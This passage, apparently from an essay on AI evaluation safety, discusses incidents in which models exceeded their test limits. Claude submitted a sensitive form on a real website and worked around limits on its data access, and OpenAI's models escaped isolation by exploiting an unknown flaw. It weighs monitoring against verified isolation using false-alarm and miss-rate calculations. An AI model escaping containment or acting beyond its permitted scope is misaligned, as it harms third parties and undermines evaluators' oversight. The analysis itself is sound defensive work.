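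In October, Anthropic restricted internet access further by cutting live web access for internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around limits on its access to data. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. The company cut access even though it reported minimal real-world impact and considered the behaviour much less serious than the earlier incidents. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the restriction will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. Taken literally, that condition is very demanding.

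The UK AI Security Institute has added controls, including real-time monitoring, and reconsidered how it designs its exercises. Although it is a specialist government body, it needed outside expertise from the National Cyber Security Centre.

Irregular has promised a white paper on internet access and other standards for such tests. EconoTimes reported that the paper still had no publication date on 3 November. Irregular has also set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment and plans far more manual review of models' actions. These measures are sensible, but the company hasn't yet publicly committed to a standard that outsiders could use to check its work.

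None of these accounts reports how many environments staff have checked since the incidents, or how many of those were online. Those numbers would show whether isolation had improved.

### Plan for failure, or prove the isolation

Developers who treat isolation as one layer of defence among several assume it will sometimes fail. Anthropic argued in September that secure infrastructure will only ever be one of the defences a developer needs, and that a model should behave properly when the other defences fail. Sophos, a security company, advises planners to assume an autonomous agent can reach the whole internet until they have proved otherwise. Sophos sells protection against such failures, but its advice fits the record of connections operators did not know about.

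Besides computing power, this approach takes staff time to review alerts, because a hacking test looks like an attack. Irregular says existing monitors flag most of the legitimate offensive actions in its tests. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 runs attack real systems, and a monitor catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Staff would receive about 1,010 alerts, and fewer than 1% would be real. Reviewers who see about a hundred false alarms for every real one may start dismissing alerts, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did with faulty training environments.

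The extra layers may also be weaker than they look on paper. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar argued that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic found them itself, but only after OpenAI's disclosure. Before July, its automated reviews generally ran after the fact and covered only a sample of test transcripts.

The alternative is to invest in verifiable isolation. A network test gives a much clearer result than a monitor's judgement about a model's intentions. If an environment should have no outside connection except the one to the model, any other traffic leaving it is a fault, so verified isolation also makes monitoring easier. One-way gateways can help where data needs to move in only one direction, but a model that exchanges messages with its environment needs traffic both ways.

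Verification requires engineering work and delays research, as OpenAI's paused workloads show. It also can't prove that software has no unknown flaws. OpenAI's models escaped from an environment that was isolated as designed by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. A developer could have checked every cable and setting beforehand and found nothing wrong.

Combining both approaches gives far more protection than either alone, if they fail independently. Take an environment with a 2% chance of an open path, a check that misses one path in 20, and a monitor that misses one case of misuse in 20. The chance that a path is open and the monitor would miss its misuse is

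0.02 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000.

Suppose that in a fifth of the cases where the check misses a path, staff have also left the monitor off because they trust the isolation. The monitor's effective miss rate then rises from 5% to 24%, and the combined chance rises to about 1 in 4,200. Staff should therefore never relax monitoring just because an environment has passed its check.

For tests that don't need the internet, verified isolation should be the first safeguard. It's cheaper than monitoring every action, and it removes most of the risk before the model starts running. Planners should still budget for monitoring and emergency response on the assumption that some environments will have internet access.

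Some tests lose much of their value offline, because real attackers use the internet. Irregular makes this argument and has a commercial interest in realistic tests, but the argument is sound. If an offline test underestimates a model's abilities, the developer may release the model with safeguards that are too weak. For the few tests that need live internet access, Anthropic plans to work with the outside evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted scope. If they can't, the developer has to accept a less realistic test or postpone testing.
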